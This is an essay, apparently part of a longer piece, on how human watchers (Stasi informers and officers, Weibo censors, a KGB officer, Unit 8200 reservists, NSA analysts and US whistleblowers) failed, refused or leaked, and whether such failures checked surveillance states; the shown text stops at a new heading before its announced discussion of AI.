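# Human watchers as a check on surveillance states, and what changes when AI replaces them

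## The people in the surveillance chain and the ways they fail it

A surveillance state watches its own population on a large scale to find and stop opposition to its rulers. In the twentieth century, this took a great many people to eavesdrop, open letters, type reports, search files and make arrests. "Watcher" here means any person whose work such a system needs, including officers, analysts, censors, technicians and informers, who secretly report on others without belonging to the security service. Some watchers lied, looked away, confided in a friend or fled abroad with documents. How much these failures protected the people being watched is a historical question, but it matters now because some writers argue that replacing watchers with AI would remove that protection.

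### The Stasi and its open files

Historians can look most closely at East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, which existed from 1950 until the winter of 1989–90. Its job was to keep the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) in power, and it called itself the party's "shield and sword". In Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015), a collection of essays on the secret police, Jens Gieseke puts its full-time staff at about 91,000 on 31 October 1989, or one for every 180 or so inhabitants, compared with one for almost 600 in the Soviet KGB. Gieseke points out that from the 1960s only a fairly small part of the staff dealt with opponents, critical writers and the churches, while mass monitoring and its paperwork absorbed more and more people. The staff also included passport inspectors and the shop assistants in the housing estate where the party leaders lived.

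The Stasi called a registered informer an "unofficial collaborator", or IM after the German. *Aktenlage* (Henke and Engelmann 1995), a conference volume on the files, gives 173,000 of them for 1989, while the BStU, the federal authority that looked after the files until 2021, gives 189,000. Both totals need careful interpretation. Bernd Florath, who writes on the informers in Münkel, lists more than 30,000 files on people who only lent the service a flat, a telephone or a letterbox, and just under 4,000 informers assigned to infiltrate circles the Stasi considered hostile. The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi documents, also describes "contact persons" who informed regularly without any registration, especially in the 1950s. Florath thinks the headcount is a poor guide to how deeply the Stasi reached into society, and that what informers did, and why, matters more.

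We know so much about the Stasi because citizens seized its files. They occupied its offices, beginning in Erfurt on 4 December 1989 and ending with the Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. The BStU notes that staff had already destroyed a good deal by then, especially in the foreign espionage department, but Roger Engelmann judges the losses small compared with those in the Nazi police archives. A law of December 1991 opened the files to research and gave people the right to see what the Stasi had gathered about them. The archive today holds 111 kilometres of records and around 41 million index cards, according to visitBerlin.

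Henke and Engelmann warn against taking the Stasi's records at face value, because its officers saw the world through their purposes and ideology, and their written rules are a poor guide to what they did. The records are also incomplete. An informer who heard something damaging and kept quiet left no trace unless a second informer reported the same conversation. The archive therefore contains only the failures that the Stasi noticed, and nobody can say how many it missed.

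### Following one remark

Suppose that in 1985 a fitter in Leipzig tells two workmates over a beer that the government is lying about the economy. The steps that follow are the ones the Stasi actually used.

For the Stasi to learn of a fitter's complaint, someone had to hear it. People who risked punishment for open disagreement shared their real opinions only with those they trusted, so the Stasi wanted informers at pub tables and family parties, Florath explains. But the service also preferred informers who believed in the cause. About half of them belonged to the SED, the ruling party, compared with 18.5 per cent of adults, and few people complain freely in front of a known loyalist. A workmate the fitter liked was therefore a more useful listener. If he had put the complaint in a letter, someone in Department M might have read it. That department worked in post-office rooms that ordinary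 postal staff could not enter, and it tried to return letters to the mail within twelve hours. If he had complained by telephone, someone in Department 26 would have heard him, but only if another department had already asked it to tap his line or that of the person he was calling.

The workmate then has to pass the remark on to his case officer, the full-time employee who instructs and questions him. They usually meet in a borrowed flat, whose occupant must keep quiet about the visitors.

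Next the case officer writes a *Treffbericht*, a report of the meeting. The Stasi-Mediathek has one from June 1989 in which an officer planned how an East German archivist, code name "Zentrum", should handle an upcoming meeting with a director of the West German Federal Archives. Once the fitter's remark is in a report, the people who read it did not hear his tone of voice and cannot tell whether he was joking. They also see only what the officer chose to include.

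A clerk looks up the name. The Stasi's Department XII kept card indexes that, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, let the service check and identify any person and establish their relation to the Stasi. An analyst then decides whether the item means anything. From August 1953, information passed from district to region to Berlin, where groups of analysts picked out what seemed relevant, and a central evaluation group eventually wrote reports for the party leadership. These people judged sources they had never met. In the foreign-intelligence arm, according to another document in the Stasi-Mediathek, the unit that obtained an item had to attach a form giving the source's code name and reliability. A single complaint from a factory would probably go no further than this, and would either take up half a line in a report on the public mood or be left out.

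Nothing more happens unless a superior opens a case. The Stasi set out its procedure in Guideline 1/76. According to the Stasi-Mediathek's summary, the process usually began with signs of a criminal offence. Officers made inquiries about the suspect's family, friends and colleagues, then drew up a plan of measures.

Finally, someone has to act on the plan, and by the 1980s there were two ways to do so. One was prosecution, which needed an interrogator, a prosecutor and a judge. A Stasi training film called "Revisor", described by the Stasi-Mediathek, follows a real man in 1985 from observation through a secret search of his flat to prison. But a remark alone seldom led to court. Roger Engelmann's chapter on criminal justice in Münkel reports that 2,572 people stood trial in 1988 after Stasi investigations, and that courts convicted 124 of them of "public disparagement", the charge closest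 to the fitter's offence. Even that charge mostly served to punish people who persisted in applying to leave the country.

The Stasi also used *Zersetzung* ("decomposition"), covert measures to ruin a person's reputation and arrange failures at work until he lost confidence in himself. It often preferred this to arresting political opponents because East Germany wanted a respectable name abroad. *Zersetzung* required no judge, but it did require people close to the victim, such as a friend to spread a rumour or a manager to block a promotion.

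The fitter's case involves an informer, a flat owner, a case officer, a clerk, an analyst and a superior before anyone detains him. Any of them could have broken the chain by doing the job badly, but the break might not have lasted, because there were two workmates at the table and either could have reported him.

### Three ways to fail

Unreliability means that reports are false or missing. A missing report can stop an abuse before it starts, because the fitter never enters the file. No watcher can protect him more completely, but the protection lasts only until someone else reports him. Often the report is missing only because the informer heard nothing. The Stasi's leaders complained for decades about the poor quality of informers' information. Helmut Müller-Enbergs, writing in Henke and Engelmann, thinks the problem was structural, because recruitment was hardest in the circles the regime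 most wanted to monitor. A false report may delay real persecution by sending officers after a false lead, or it may start the persecution of someone who had said nothing.

Discretion is the room a watcher has to decide what to record, pass on, ignore or act on. Every person in the fitter's case had some. The workmate could forget the remark, the officer could leave it out, and the superior could decline to open a case. Any of them might also warn him, which would take more courage. Florath describes informers who did only as much as they could square with their consciences, and others whom the Stasi dropped as "unproductive" or "unreliable". He also describes some who used their discretion to report without restraint on every neighbour. Looking away stops an abuse if the watcher was the only way to reach the victim. Otherwise it delays the abuse while the officer finds another source. The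 effect also depends on where in the chain it happens. A judge who refused to convict would have blocked a prison sentence but not *Zersetzung*.

Disclosure covers leaks, in which someone with authorised access gives away secrets, and defection, in which a member of the service goes over to an opponent of the state, usually with knowledge or documents. Outsiders mostly learn of an abusive programme only after it has been running for some time. Publicity may end the programme or make the next one harder to start, but it does not undo the harm already done.

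A Stasi informer could get out by telling a friend or a pastor about the secret tie. The service called this "deconspiration". It made the informer useless as an agent, so the Stasi usually broke off contact and archived the file. Florath finds that many informers got out in the 1980s, either by confessing or by withdrawing step by step. But the Stasi sometimes turned on those who had talked, and it was prepared to destroy their standing by spreading the word that they had been Stasi spies.

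### Checks and friction

None of this yet shows that the watchers' failures usefully restrained the state. Surveillance states produced a great deal of friction, which slows all of a service's work, good or bad, whereas a check restrains abuse in particular.

Arno Polzin, in Münkel, estimates that in the late 1980s the Stasi could have listened to at most 4,000 telephone calls at once, and says it had far too few staff to evaluate what it might have heard. An internal thesis claimed that one reader in the post department got through about 800 letters a day. Polzin finds it hard to believe that this was a regular day's work, given the different handwritings and the growing list of things to look for. People were protected when nobody had time to read their letters, but so were foreign agents, whom the Stasi was trying to find partly by opening mail.

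A rough way to tell friction from a check is to imagine a more dangerous target. The failure was friction if the watcher would have let a real spy or a murderer slip by just as easily, and a check if the watcher let the fitter go because he was only a man complaining over a beer. The files rarely record the reason, so many cases will stay doubtful.

Friction may well have spared more people than conscience did, because so much went unread. But a state can reduce friction by spending money, as the Stasi tried to do, growing from about 16,000 staff in 1956 to 91,000 in 1989 and adding machines that opened and resealed letters. It is less clear how spending could stop an informer from feeling sorry for someone.

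Even when reports reached the top, leaders could ignore them. On 13 November 1989 the minister, Erich Mielke, told East Germany's parliament that his service had reported all kinds of shortcomings, including how many doctors and teachers were leaving the country, and that much of this had not been taken into account. If he was right, ignoring the reports protected nobody in particular, and the government missed warnings it could have used.

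The test for each case below is whether the failure protected anyone and who was harmed or put at risk by it, since someone usually was. When an informer invents a conversation to satisfy his officer, he protects himself at the expense of the person he names. An informer who confesses to her friends takes a risk herself to protect them.

Discretion sometimes protected people in ways that are hard to call a check on abuse. Henke and Engelmann recount a case from the early 1970s, studied by Rainer Eckert, in which the Stasi targeted a group of mostly young people who wanted a "democratic socialism". It used informers, mail interception, arrests, interrogations and *Zersetzung*, but none of them were prosecuted, probably only because one was the nephew of a Politburo member. Someone's discretion protected that group, though a group with the same ideas and no such uncle could not have counted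 on it.

Bruno Haid's case is almost the reverse. As deputy prosecutor general, he demanded in the summer of 1956 that the Stasi stop interfering in the appointment of prosecutors, about as direct a challenge as anyone in his position could make. He lost his post in April 1958, and the Stasi kept its effective veto over the prosecutors and judges who handled its cases.

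## Officers and analysts who used their discretion

Bruno Haid challenged the Stasi openly and lost his post. An officer who wants to spare someone can usually do it more quietly, and most of the ways to do so look like ordinary work.

The case officer can leave the Leipzig fitter's remark out of his report of the meeting. His superior then has nothing to question, and if the remark surfaces later through another informer, the officer can say he forgot it. An analyst can grade the remark as unimportant. That leaves a written grade that somebody may later dispute, but grading reports is the analyst's job, and a deliberately wrong grade is hard to tell from a mistake. Delay is a little riskier because files are dated, though anyone in an overworked office has an excuse. Closing an open case is riskier still, because somebody has to sign the decision, and if the suspect later does something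 serious, people will ask who let him go.

In the cases described so far, the danger to the watcher grows with how much his superiors can see. Warning the target is different because superiors may never learn of a phone call, but if they do, the officer has no innocent explanation for it. His safety also depends on whether the person he helped can keep quiet. Everyone sees an open refusal at once, and the consequences for the officer depend on how the state treats its own people.

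### Letting posts through

Liu Lipeng worked from 2011 to 2013 as a censor for Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform. *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu (2026), describes how little discretion the job gave him. Software marked the most forbidden phrases, such as "Tiananmen massacre", in red and blocked them automatically. It marked milder words, such as "government", in orange and left those posts for a person to judge. Each censor got through about 3,000 posts an hour, so Liu Lipeng had little more than a second to decide on each one.

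He had taken the job because he had nothing better, and he did it indifferently until 23 July 2011, when two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou and 40 people died. Orders arrived to use only the official death toll, favour heart-warming stories and avoid discussing the causes, while his team rushed to delete a large number of angry posts. After that, he sometimes let posts through even though he knew they broke the rules.

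By 2013 Liu had gone much further, according to *Me and My Censor* (Made in China Journal, 2025) by the novelist Murong Xuecun, whom he later helped. For four months Liu deleted almost nothing. He let three or four thousand posts pile up and then released them with one click. He also restored deleted posts and lifted bans on accounts. A woman from Hong Kong, whom Murong calls Jenny Ho, had been unable to use her account for several weeks after writing about protests there when a stranger emailed to say he had unblocked it. Liu thought he was risking a reprimand, a worse appraisal or, at most, dismissal, and he had already decided to leave.

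Liu took a far greater risk on his last day, in May 2013. Weibo had just cancelled Murong's account, which had close to four million followers. The order had come from too high up for Liu to quietly restore the account, so he copied two screenshots showing who had given the order and sent them to a friend of Murong's from an internet café. He thought he might get three years in prison for it. He also kept internal censorship records, added to them in a later job, and helped to publish them after emigrating in 2020.

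His approvals let readers see posts, and may also have kept some of the people who wrote them away from the police. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, interviewed an unnamed former Weibo censor for *Read and delete* (2016) but could not verify his account. He said that censors collected the posts they removed in a "big form", which went to headquarters in Beijing and then to the police. A manager once let slip that the police needed the form to arrest people, though the former censor knew of no particular arrest that followed. If he was right, a post that a censor approved stayed off the form, at least for a while. But he also said that a separate check-up team looked for posts the censors had missed, so the first censor's decision was not final. His story is so close to Liu's that he may well be Liu, so he shouldn't be counted as a second lenient censor.

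Murong also had his own censor, whom he calls Jia Jia, because Weibo assigned one to each of its most prominent users. She phoned him when she deleted a post, and sometimes told him which names and events to avoid. He found her considerate and still writes of her with affection. It is hard to say whether she was lenient, because her advice kept him out of trouble for a time but also led him, a popular critic, to censor himself, as her employer wanted. When his account vanished and he asked who was responsible, she reminded him that she had signed a non-disclosure agreement and had a life too.

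### Warning people

Viktor Orekhov was a captain in the operations department of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In the late 1970s he gave secret information to Mark Morozov, a Moscow dissident, who passed it on. Most of what we know about this comes from *A Chronicle of Current Events*, an underground journal that recorded arrests and political trials. According to its report on Morozov's June 1979 trial, he told people in advance about searches on 15 May 1978 and about the arrest of another dissident, Alexander Podrabinek. JTA's *Former KGB officer who aided dissidents immigrates to U.S* also names Natan Sharansky, Alexander Ginzburg and Andrei Sakharov among the people Orekhov tried to help.

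Several of these attempts failed. The Chronicle's *Arrests, Searches, Interrogations, ’78* (1978) mentions that someone phoned several people on the day of Podrabinek's arrest to tell them it was coming, but the KGB still arrested him. By March 1978, Sharansky and Ginzburg were also in custody, and Morozov's circle was pasting up leaflets demanding their release.

A warning was probably more useful before a search. When KGB officers searched homes in Moscow and Leningrad that year, they took books by Solzhenitsyn, a typewriter, tape recorders and cameras. A family that knew the date could have moved such things to a neighbour's flat. This mattered because Soviet courts treated copying banned books or passing them on as a crime, and most of the charges against Morozov himself were for doing so. The Chronicle does not record how many households used their warnings to hide things.

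By the end of October 1978 investigators had a criminal case against Orekhov, and on 1 November they detained Morozov. They questioned witnesses about "information leaks". Morozov said that soon after his arrest they showed him Orekhov's testimony about what Orekhov had passed on, with a request from Orekhov that Morozov confirm it, and he did.

Captain Orekhov had given Morozov advance notice of searches of other people, and their contact then became part of the case against Morozov. One charge was that he had given Orekhov a banned book by Valentin Turchin, although Orekhov had said that his superiors knew about such gifts and did not object, since his work entitled him to read forbidden literature. Morozov said he testified at length because a KGB colonel had promised him a suspended sentence, but he was sentenced to five years' exile.

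Orekhov was punished more severely. The Chronicle, relying on Morozov, gave his sentence as 10 to 12 years, but Amnesty International's *Viktor Orekhov* (1996) and JTA both put it at eight years in a labour colony. He was released in 1986. He was not cleared when the Soviet Union ended. In March 1995 Russian police found a pistol in his car, and a court sentenced him to three years, although witnesses said the pistol did not work. An appeal cut the sentence to one year because, as The Moscow Times' *Dissident Orekhov's Term Reduced* explains, the harsher law used to sentence him took effect only after his arrest. Amnesty reported allegations that the authorities had fabricated the case to punish him for his past and for criticising the promotion of a former KGB colleague, General Anatoly Trofimov.

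Orekhov also asked Russia's military courts to overturn his old conviction. They replied that he had disclosed state secrets and that the sentence was correct. The criminal record shut him out of many jobs, and later in the 1990s he emigrated to the United States.

### Refusing to serve

On 12 September 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, published a letter to the prime minister and their commanders. Israel does not fit the definition of a surveillance state given earlier, because the signatories were objecting to the surveillance of Palestinians under military rule. The case belongs here because, according to the signatories, Palestinians had none of the strong legal safeguards that protected Israeli citizens from this kind of spying. *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu* (Institute for Palestine Studies, 2014) accuses the army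 of using what it collected for political persecution and to recruit collaborators, whether or not the people targeted had anything to do with violence.

Only those who were still reservists had any work to refuse. According to Greenberg's *Israel Intelligence Reservists Say They’ll No Longer Spy On Palestinians*, there were 27 of them, and they refused only work against Palestinians.

Some of the signatories had been refusing quietly for some time. Elior Levy met six of them, whom he identifies only by their initials in *Intel troops*. One, R., told him that commanders in the unit phoned reservists directly instead of sending an official call-up, so R. could say that he had an exam or a trip abroad. This let him refuse without defying an order or making his commander notice that anything was wrong. Others shared the signatories' views but stayed silent. One friend agreed "100 percent" with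 the letter but feared for his career, and the person who first told N., another signatory, about the plan lost his nerve and did not sign.

St. Louis Jewish Light's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014) reported that the army's chief spokesman promised serious disciplinary action. A former head of military intelligence said the letter's signatories represented a "fringe percentage" of soldiers, according to Levy, in *Palestinians hail 8200 protest letter*. Evidence that the letter protected anyone is much harder to find. The signatories wanted to make the Israeli public think, and perhaps they did, but none of these reports mentions an operation that changed because of them.

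An earlier refusal did stop a bombing. In January 2003, after an attack in Tel Aviv killed 23 people, the army planned to bomb a building in the southern Gaza Strip that belonged to Fatah, a Palestinian political movement. Levy's sources in Israeli intelligence say that the unit had orders to find out when people were inside, no matter who they were, so that the strike could go ahead. A second lieutenant refused to pass on the information, and the army called off the strike. It then put him on trial, removed him from his position and gave him administrative duties.

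A single junior officer could do this because the strike depended on his answer and there was little time to get it from someone else. The 27 reservists, by contrast, were withdrawing from a large organisation that could call up other people. Unit 8200 went on to teach the lieutenant's case in every training course, and instructors led trainees to conclude that in the unit there was no such thing as a "manifestly unlawful order", the kind that an Israeli soldier must disobey. The lesson relied on a military inquiry's finding that the lieutenant had been ordered to make sure the building was empty, which was close to the opposite of the truth if Levy's sources are right.

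### The same freedom, used against people

Liu Lipeng wanted someone to pass on his screenshots, so he looked through Murong's communication records and picked a friend who seemed unlikely to attract attention. Liu meant well, but a jealous former boyfriend with the same job could have opened the same records.

Soldiers in Unit 8200 did worse for fun. The signatories told Levy that intercepted sex chats were very popular in the unit, and that soldiers knew whom to listen to, and when, to find them. One department turned off the lights on its floor and played a recording at full volume to several dozen people. Soldiers also passed round couples' private pictures and joked about how ugly a family's children were. When one signatory told his friends that this was wrong, they replied that it hurt nobody. He said the commanders knew and saw no problem with it.

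Unlike the sex chats, which served no state purpose, another practice the signatories described was official policy. The unit told its soldiers to note a person's debts, illnesses or homosexuality because Israel could use them to press that person into becoming an informer. Soldiers who conscientiously recorded these details were obeying orders, and a soldier who deliberately left one out may have spared someone a great deal of harm.

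In September 2013, George Ellard, the inspector general of the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Senator Charles Grassley that his office had confirmed 12 instances of deliberate misuse of the agency's eavesdropping powers since the start of 2003. Several involved lovers or former lovers. One civilian employee abroad listened to the calls of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003, and was caught only because one of them became suspicious and told another government employee. In 2005 a member of the armed forces searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. Twelve cases in ten years is very few for so large an agency, but the count includes only people who were caught or confessed, and the civilian employee continued for about five years.

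Loose discretion can also do harm when nobody has a private motive. The FBI may search some communications that the government collects for foreign intelligence if it has good reason to expect relevant results. In an April 2022 ruling, made public a year later, the court that oversees this surveillance described an analyst who had searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers thought only eight of the names had foreign ties that justified a search. Press reports on the ruling put the FBI's improper searches at more than 278,000. The FBI said these came before it tightened its procedures. Most of the searches look more like carelessness about the rules than spying for personal reasons, but they reached far more people than the 12 NSA cases did.

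Some writers count abuses like these as a point in favour of machines, which have no former girlfriends to look up.

Watchers can also use their discretion to do more than they are asked. One of Liu's colleagues, whom Murong calls Chen Min, recognised an account belonging to Wang Dan, an exiled leader of the 1989 student protests. A senior manager came from Beijing to praise Chen's "high level of awareness" and gave him a bonus of 400 yuan, in a job that paid 2,000 or 3,000 yuan a month. The former censor who spoke to CPJ remembered colleagues who went beyond their assigned work to look for "reactionaries". Censors were praised for such zeal, whereas lenient ones could at best hope to go unnoticed. Any service that rewards its staff for finding enemies probably encourages them to use their discretion harshly.

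### How common was leniency?

Nobody knows how common such discretion is. We know about Orekhov because the KGB caught him, about Liu because he emigrated and told his story, and about the reservists because they wrote to the prime minister. The safest forms are probably the most common, but, like an informer's silence, they leave the least evidence.

The known cases are little help in estimating how many officers quietly protected people. Ten known cases would imply about 100 such officers if one in ten eventually becomes known, and about 10,000 if one in a thousand does. Historians cannot tell from the files which rate is right.

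Former watchers also have a motive to remember the times they were lenient. When Liu first spoke to Murong, he wanted to testify that he had been a Weibo censor but was "not a bad person". Other people support parts of his story, since Murong received the screenshots and Jenny Ho got her account back, but Liu is the only source for the four months of mass approvals.

The number of forbidden posts that survive is not a reliable measure of leniency, because posts also survive for other reasons. Liu had a Weibo account, under the name "Ordinary Fascist", on which he mocked the Communist Party. His colleagues let these posts through because they were looking for coloured flags, which he knew how to avoid triggering. *The limits of commercialized censorship in China* (Miller, 2018) attributes most of the gaps in Chinese censorship to a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone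 to do a job as ordered when their aims differ from yours. The government leaves censorship to private companies, whose interests differ from its own. On this view, a critical post may survive even if no individual censor chose to be lenient.

Weibo's check-up team may have had better evidence. If its records showed that one censor missed political posts far more often than pornography, while his colleagues missed both about equally, that would suggest leniency rather than tiredness. Even then, he might have been bad at spotting political allusions.

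We can say with more confidence that most watchers did what their superiors wanted. Liu's colleagues mostly did not care who had posted what and did their work mechanically. The signatories of the Unit 8200 letter, who had reason to look for allies, told Levy that most people in the unit obeyed without asking questions. Open refusals were rare, and the count of them is more reliable because they are hard to hide. The 2014 letter was the first of its kind from the unit's reservists, and one signatory said that nobody that year had done what the second lieutenant did in 2003.

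## Defectors and whistleblowers who took secrets out

Viktor Orekhov could warn only the households whose searches he knew about, and only until his arrest. A watcher who wants to stop a whole programme has to reach people outside it who have some power over the state. Reaching them can fail at more points than leaving a line out of a report.

### What a disclosure needs

The clerk who looked up the Leipzig fitter's name would have had trouble exposing how the Stasi treated people like him. She would have known that an officer was interested in him, but probably not what the officer planned to do. A West German reporter would have asked her for a document, because the Stasi could deny her story and might even have sent her. She would have had to get the document out of the building and over the border, and she would have been wise to leave with it, because few people handled the file and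 the Stasi could have traced the leak to her. An editor in Hamburg would also have had to believe her. Publication would have helped the fitter only if somebody with power over the Stasi cared what a Hamburg newspaper printed.

A disclosure therefore needs access, proof, a way out, a publisher or foreign service that believes it, and someone able to act on it. The last of these is easy to overlook because a famous leak looks like a success whatever happens next. The people who can act also have their own interests, which may have little to do with those of the people under surveillance.

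### Werner Stiller's microfilm

Werner Stiller was a first lieutenant in the Stasi's foreign-intelligence arm, in a section that stole Western nuclear research. On the evening of 18 January 1979 he crossed into West Berlin at Friedrichstrasse station. He gave the West German foreign intelligence service, the BND, 20,000 pages on microfilm, according to *Werner Stiller* (Glocke, 2002).

He had good access, which improved in November 1978 when he became party secretary for his department, but getting out was much harder. His girlfriend, Helga Michnowski, had a brother in Bavaria who put them in touch with the BND, and the couple began sending it coded letters. The Stasi's radio monitors noticed the BND's coded replies, and a team began searching for an unknown agent it called "Schakal" (jackal). Then the mail inspectors of Department M found one of his letters, written in invisible ink. Glocke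 estimates that he was a day and a half from discovery when he left.

The BND had sent Stiller forged papers, but he thought the border guards would spot them. According to Stasi-Mediathek's *Tatortuntersuchungsprotokoll zum Diebstahl von geheimen Unterlagen durch Werner Stiller*, which presents the Stasi's report on the scene of the theft, he instead went to his office after hours, took documents from the safe of his department head's secretary, and used them to leave through the passage the Stasi kept for its own agents. Michnowski and her son travelled to Poland the same day and, after several mishaps, reached the West with help from the West German embassy in Warsaw.

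The BND had reason to believe him because he had been supplying leads on East German agents for more than six months. The authorities arrested 17 informers, and the Stasi recalled at least 15 more for fear that he would expose them. Chronik der Mauer, an online chronicle of the Berlin Wall, credits him with unmasking 44 agents, a total that may include people who were never arrested. He also identified the Stasi's spy chief, Markus Wolf, in a photograph. Until then, Western services had not known what Wolf looked like.

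All of this damaged East Germany's spying abroad but did very little for the people the Stasi was watching at home. The defector's microfilm gave the BND its first full picture of how the Stasi worked, especially the branch that stole Western science and technology. West German police could arrest a spy in Munich, but they had no power over a case officer in Leipzig. The Stasi reacted by tightening its internal security, which if anything made it harder for the next officer to get documents out.

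Stiller does not seem to have wanted to help the people under surveillance either. As a student he had informed on his classmates, and Glocke finds no serious political motive for his defection. He had quarrelled with his superiors, his marriage was failing, and he wanted a good start in the West, where he later became an investment banker. He said afterwards that the crushing of the Prague Spring in 1968 had broken his faith in the state, but nobody can check this against the files. His superiors had praised his loyalty to the party, so a service that tried to screen out people likely to have moral qualms would still have hired him.

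Stiller risked a death sentence and left his wife and children behind. More than twenty years later, Glocke thought Stiller still had to fear revenge from former colleagues. Some relatives of the agents he exposed learned of their double lives only when the police came. According to the Press Herald's obituary of Stiller, a superior who had seen him with Michnowski told him to behave correctly and think of his family.

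### The list of 23 informers

Another Stasi defector named people who had spied on East Germans, but the Stasi was already collapsing by then. On 29 January 1990 the domestic intelligence office of the West German state of Hesse told the state's interior minister about the officer's list of 23 prominent informers. One was Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who had defended many dissidents and now led Democratic Awakening, a party allied with Chancellor Helmut Kohl's Christian Democrats. East Germany's first free parliamentary election was seven weeks away.

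The officer had got out safely and his information about Schnur was correct, but he had given the West Germans names without files. *The History of the Stasi* leaves open whether anyone in Kohl's party believed him. Two intelligence offices confirmed the names, but politicians had good reason to suspect a plot to ruin the new parties and were reluctant to discuss the matter before the election. In early January, civil-rights activists in East Berlin had received anonymous letters about Schnur that gave the correct Stasi unit and one of his code names. They also kept quiet because they lacked evidence.

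The proof came from Rostock, Schnur's home town, where a citizens' committee, a prosecutor and archivists found 31 full folders on his work as an informer since 1964. He denied everything when the committee confronted him in early March, but confessed and resigned a few days before the election, in which his party won 0.9 per cent of the vote.

The list came too late to protect Schnur's clients. In 1988, while defending the singer Stephan Krawczyk, he met his case officer almost every night and passed on what his clients had told him in confidence. An officer who exposed him then would have helped them greatly. By January 1990 citizens had occupied the Stasi's headquarters, and exposing him could do little more than keep him out of government.

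*The History of the Stasi* is critical of the officers who started naming informers that winter. Some wanted to turn public attention away from themselves, and some were paid by the press or Western services. Others were taking revenge on informers who had broken with the Stasi and gone into politics. A true disclosure could therefore punish someone for breaking with the Stasi rather than for having worked for it. This was one argument for giving the public orderly access to the files instead of leaving disclosure to whoever held each secret.

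### Christopher Pyle and the Army's files

The United States is not a surveillance state as defined earlier, but it offers the best evidence of what a disclosure can do when courts and legislators are free to act on it.

In March 1968 Captain Christopher Pyle was teaching at the US Army's intelligence school in Maryland. He tells the story in American RadioWorks' *Chris Pyle*. After he lectured on what the Army needed to know before entering a city during a riot, a young officer said Pyle didn't know much about the subject and offered to arrange a briefing. Across the post, Pyle found 13 teletype machines printing reports from about 1,500 agents in 300 offices on every demonstration of 20 or more people. He also saw a volume of police photographs of civil-rights leaders and a punch card about a speech by Arlo Tatum, who advised conscientious objectors.

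Pyle told his host that this was terrific work and asked for something to show his students. The briefer tore off five and a half feet of printout. One report on it was about a meeting in a Unitarian church.

To get out, he only had to wait for his discharge that July. Common Dreams (2020) recounts that *The New York Times* turned down his article. The *Washington Monthly* published it in January 1970, and 41 other newspapers then carried it.

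The Army tried to hide the evidence. According to *Senator Sam Ervin And the Army Spy Scandal Of 1970-1971*, officers removed the items Pyle had mentioned from the files and phoned agents around the country to tell them to hide their records until the controversy passed. A clerk later recalled that an order to destroy a compendium did not mention destroying the information in it. The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us* reports that the Army first denied the allegations and then put its own spin on them.

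Pyle, a retired captain, might have lost that argument alone, but he found other former agents willing to talk, and he says one of them appeared in the news about every two weeks. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, a conservative who distrusted government power, took up the case and hired Pyle as a consultant. In *Hearings on Privacy, III*, Ervin put the statements of three more former agents into the Congressional Record.

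The Army stopped most of its domestic spying in the summer of 1970, before Ervin's hearings began. Pyle thinks it stopped because it knew they were coming. That same summer a White House aide, Tom Charles Huston, drew up a plan for illegal surveillance of anti-war activists. By Pyle's account, the Army objected that it could no longer keep anything secret because the newspapers were full of stories about it. If he is right, his disclosure also discouraged the Army from joining a programme that had barely begun. Pyle is not a neutral witness, but his explanation is plausible.

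Ervin was more cautious in his preface to the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972). He wrote that the systematic monitoring seemed to have ended "for the moment", but that officials had undoubtedly hidden many records. One headquarters in Texas had reported the equivalent of 100,000 file cards on "personalities of interest". The country seems to have lost little by ending the programme, since the Army's general counsel called the files the most worthless things he had ever seen.

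The courts did less. Tatum, the man on the punch card, sued, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. The majority held that plaintiffs had to show a specific harm, and that being discouraged from speaking by the mere existence of the surveillance was not enough. Pyle complains that the plaintiffs could not show what the Army had done with its information without seeing the Army's files. William Rehnquist cast the deciding vote despite his earlier involvement in the case. As a Justice Department official, he had testified to Ervin that it had no merit and had kept the disputed printouts in his office.

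Ervin tried every year until he retired in 1974 to pass a law against military spying on civilians, and failed each time. The Department of Defense had its own rule, *Acquisition of Information Concerning Persons and Organizations*, which limited the collection of information on people with no tie to the military and was still in force in a reissued form in 1980. The military could rewrite such a rule at any time, and History News Network's *US Army spying is drawing attention to the scandals of the past* discusses a later report that the Army was again spying at home.

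In 1974, with some help from Pyle, Congress passed the Privacy Act, which restricted government files on lawful political activity. According to Pyle, the Army burned its files over the Christmas holidays beforehand so that nobody could ask to see them. Burning the files prevented their further use against people, but also destroyed those people's evidence of what the Army had done.

Pyle's punishment was light. He says the Army put him on President Nixon's list of enemies, and the tax authorities audited him. They found his wife had overpaid by $154 and refunded it.

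### Mark Klein's diagrams

Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, learned about government surveillance through his work on the company's cables. Gizmodo's *Mark Klein, AT&T Whistleblower Who Exposed NSA's Mass Surveillance, Dies* reports that government agents came to his building in 2002 to set up a new room, 641A. A device called a splitter copied the internet traffic passing through and sent the copy to the room for the NSA. Klein worked out the room's purpose while still at AT&T. He had recently retired when he read in late 2005 that the NSA was spying on Americans, and he decided to come forward.

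Early in 2006 he took more than a hundred pages of AT&T diagrams and tables to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. He also went to major newspapers and to Congress. His proof was better than Pyle's because the documents showed how the equipment was wired, and AT&T confirmed they were genuine.

EFF used Klein's evidence to sue AT&T and later the NSA. Congress could have acted on that evidence too, but in 2008 it changed the law to protect the phone companies. The new law required courts to dismiss suits against them if the attorney general certified that the surveillance had not happened, was legal, or had the president's authorisation. The attorney general filed the certificate that September, and in June 2009 a judge dismissed EFF's case against AT&T along with dozens of others.

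The suit against the NSA lasted more than a decade before the Supreme Court declined to revive it. Meanwhile the interception, which EFF identifies as part of a programme called Upstream, went on. Klein seems to have suffered only modest consequences, as he no longer had a job to lose and the government did not prosecute him. He died on 8 March 2025, aged 79 (Cooney, 2025, *Whistleblower Mark Klein, who brought NSA's mass surveillance of Americans to light*).

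### The NSA officials who complained first

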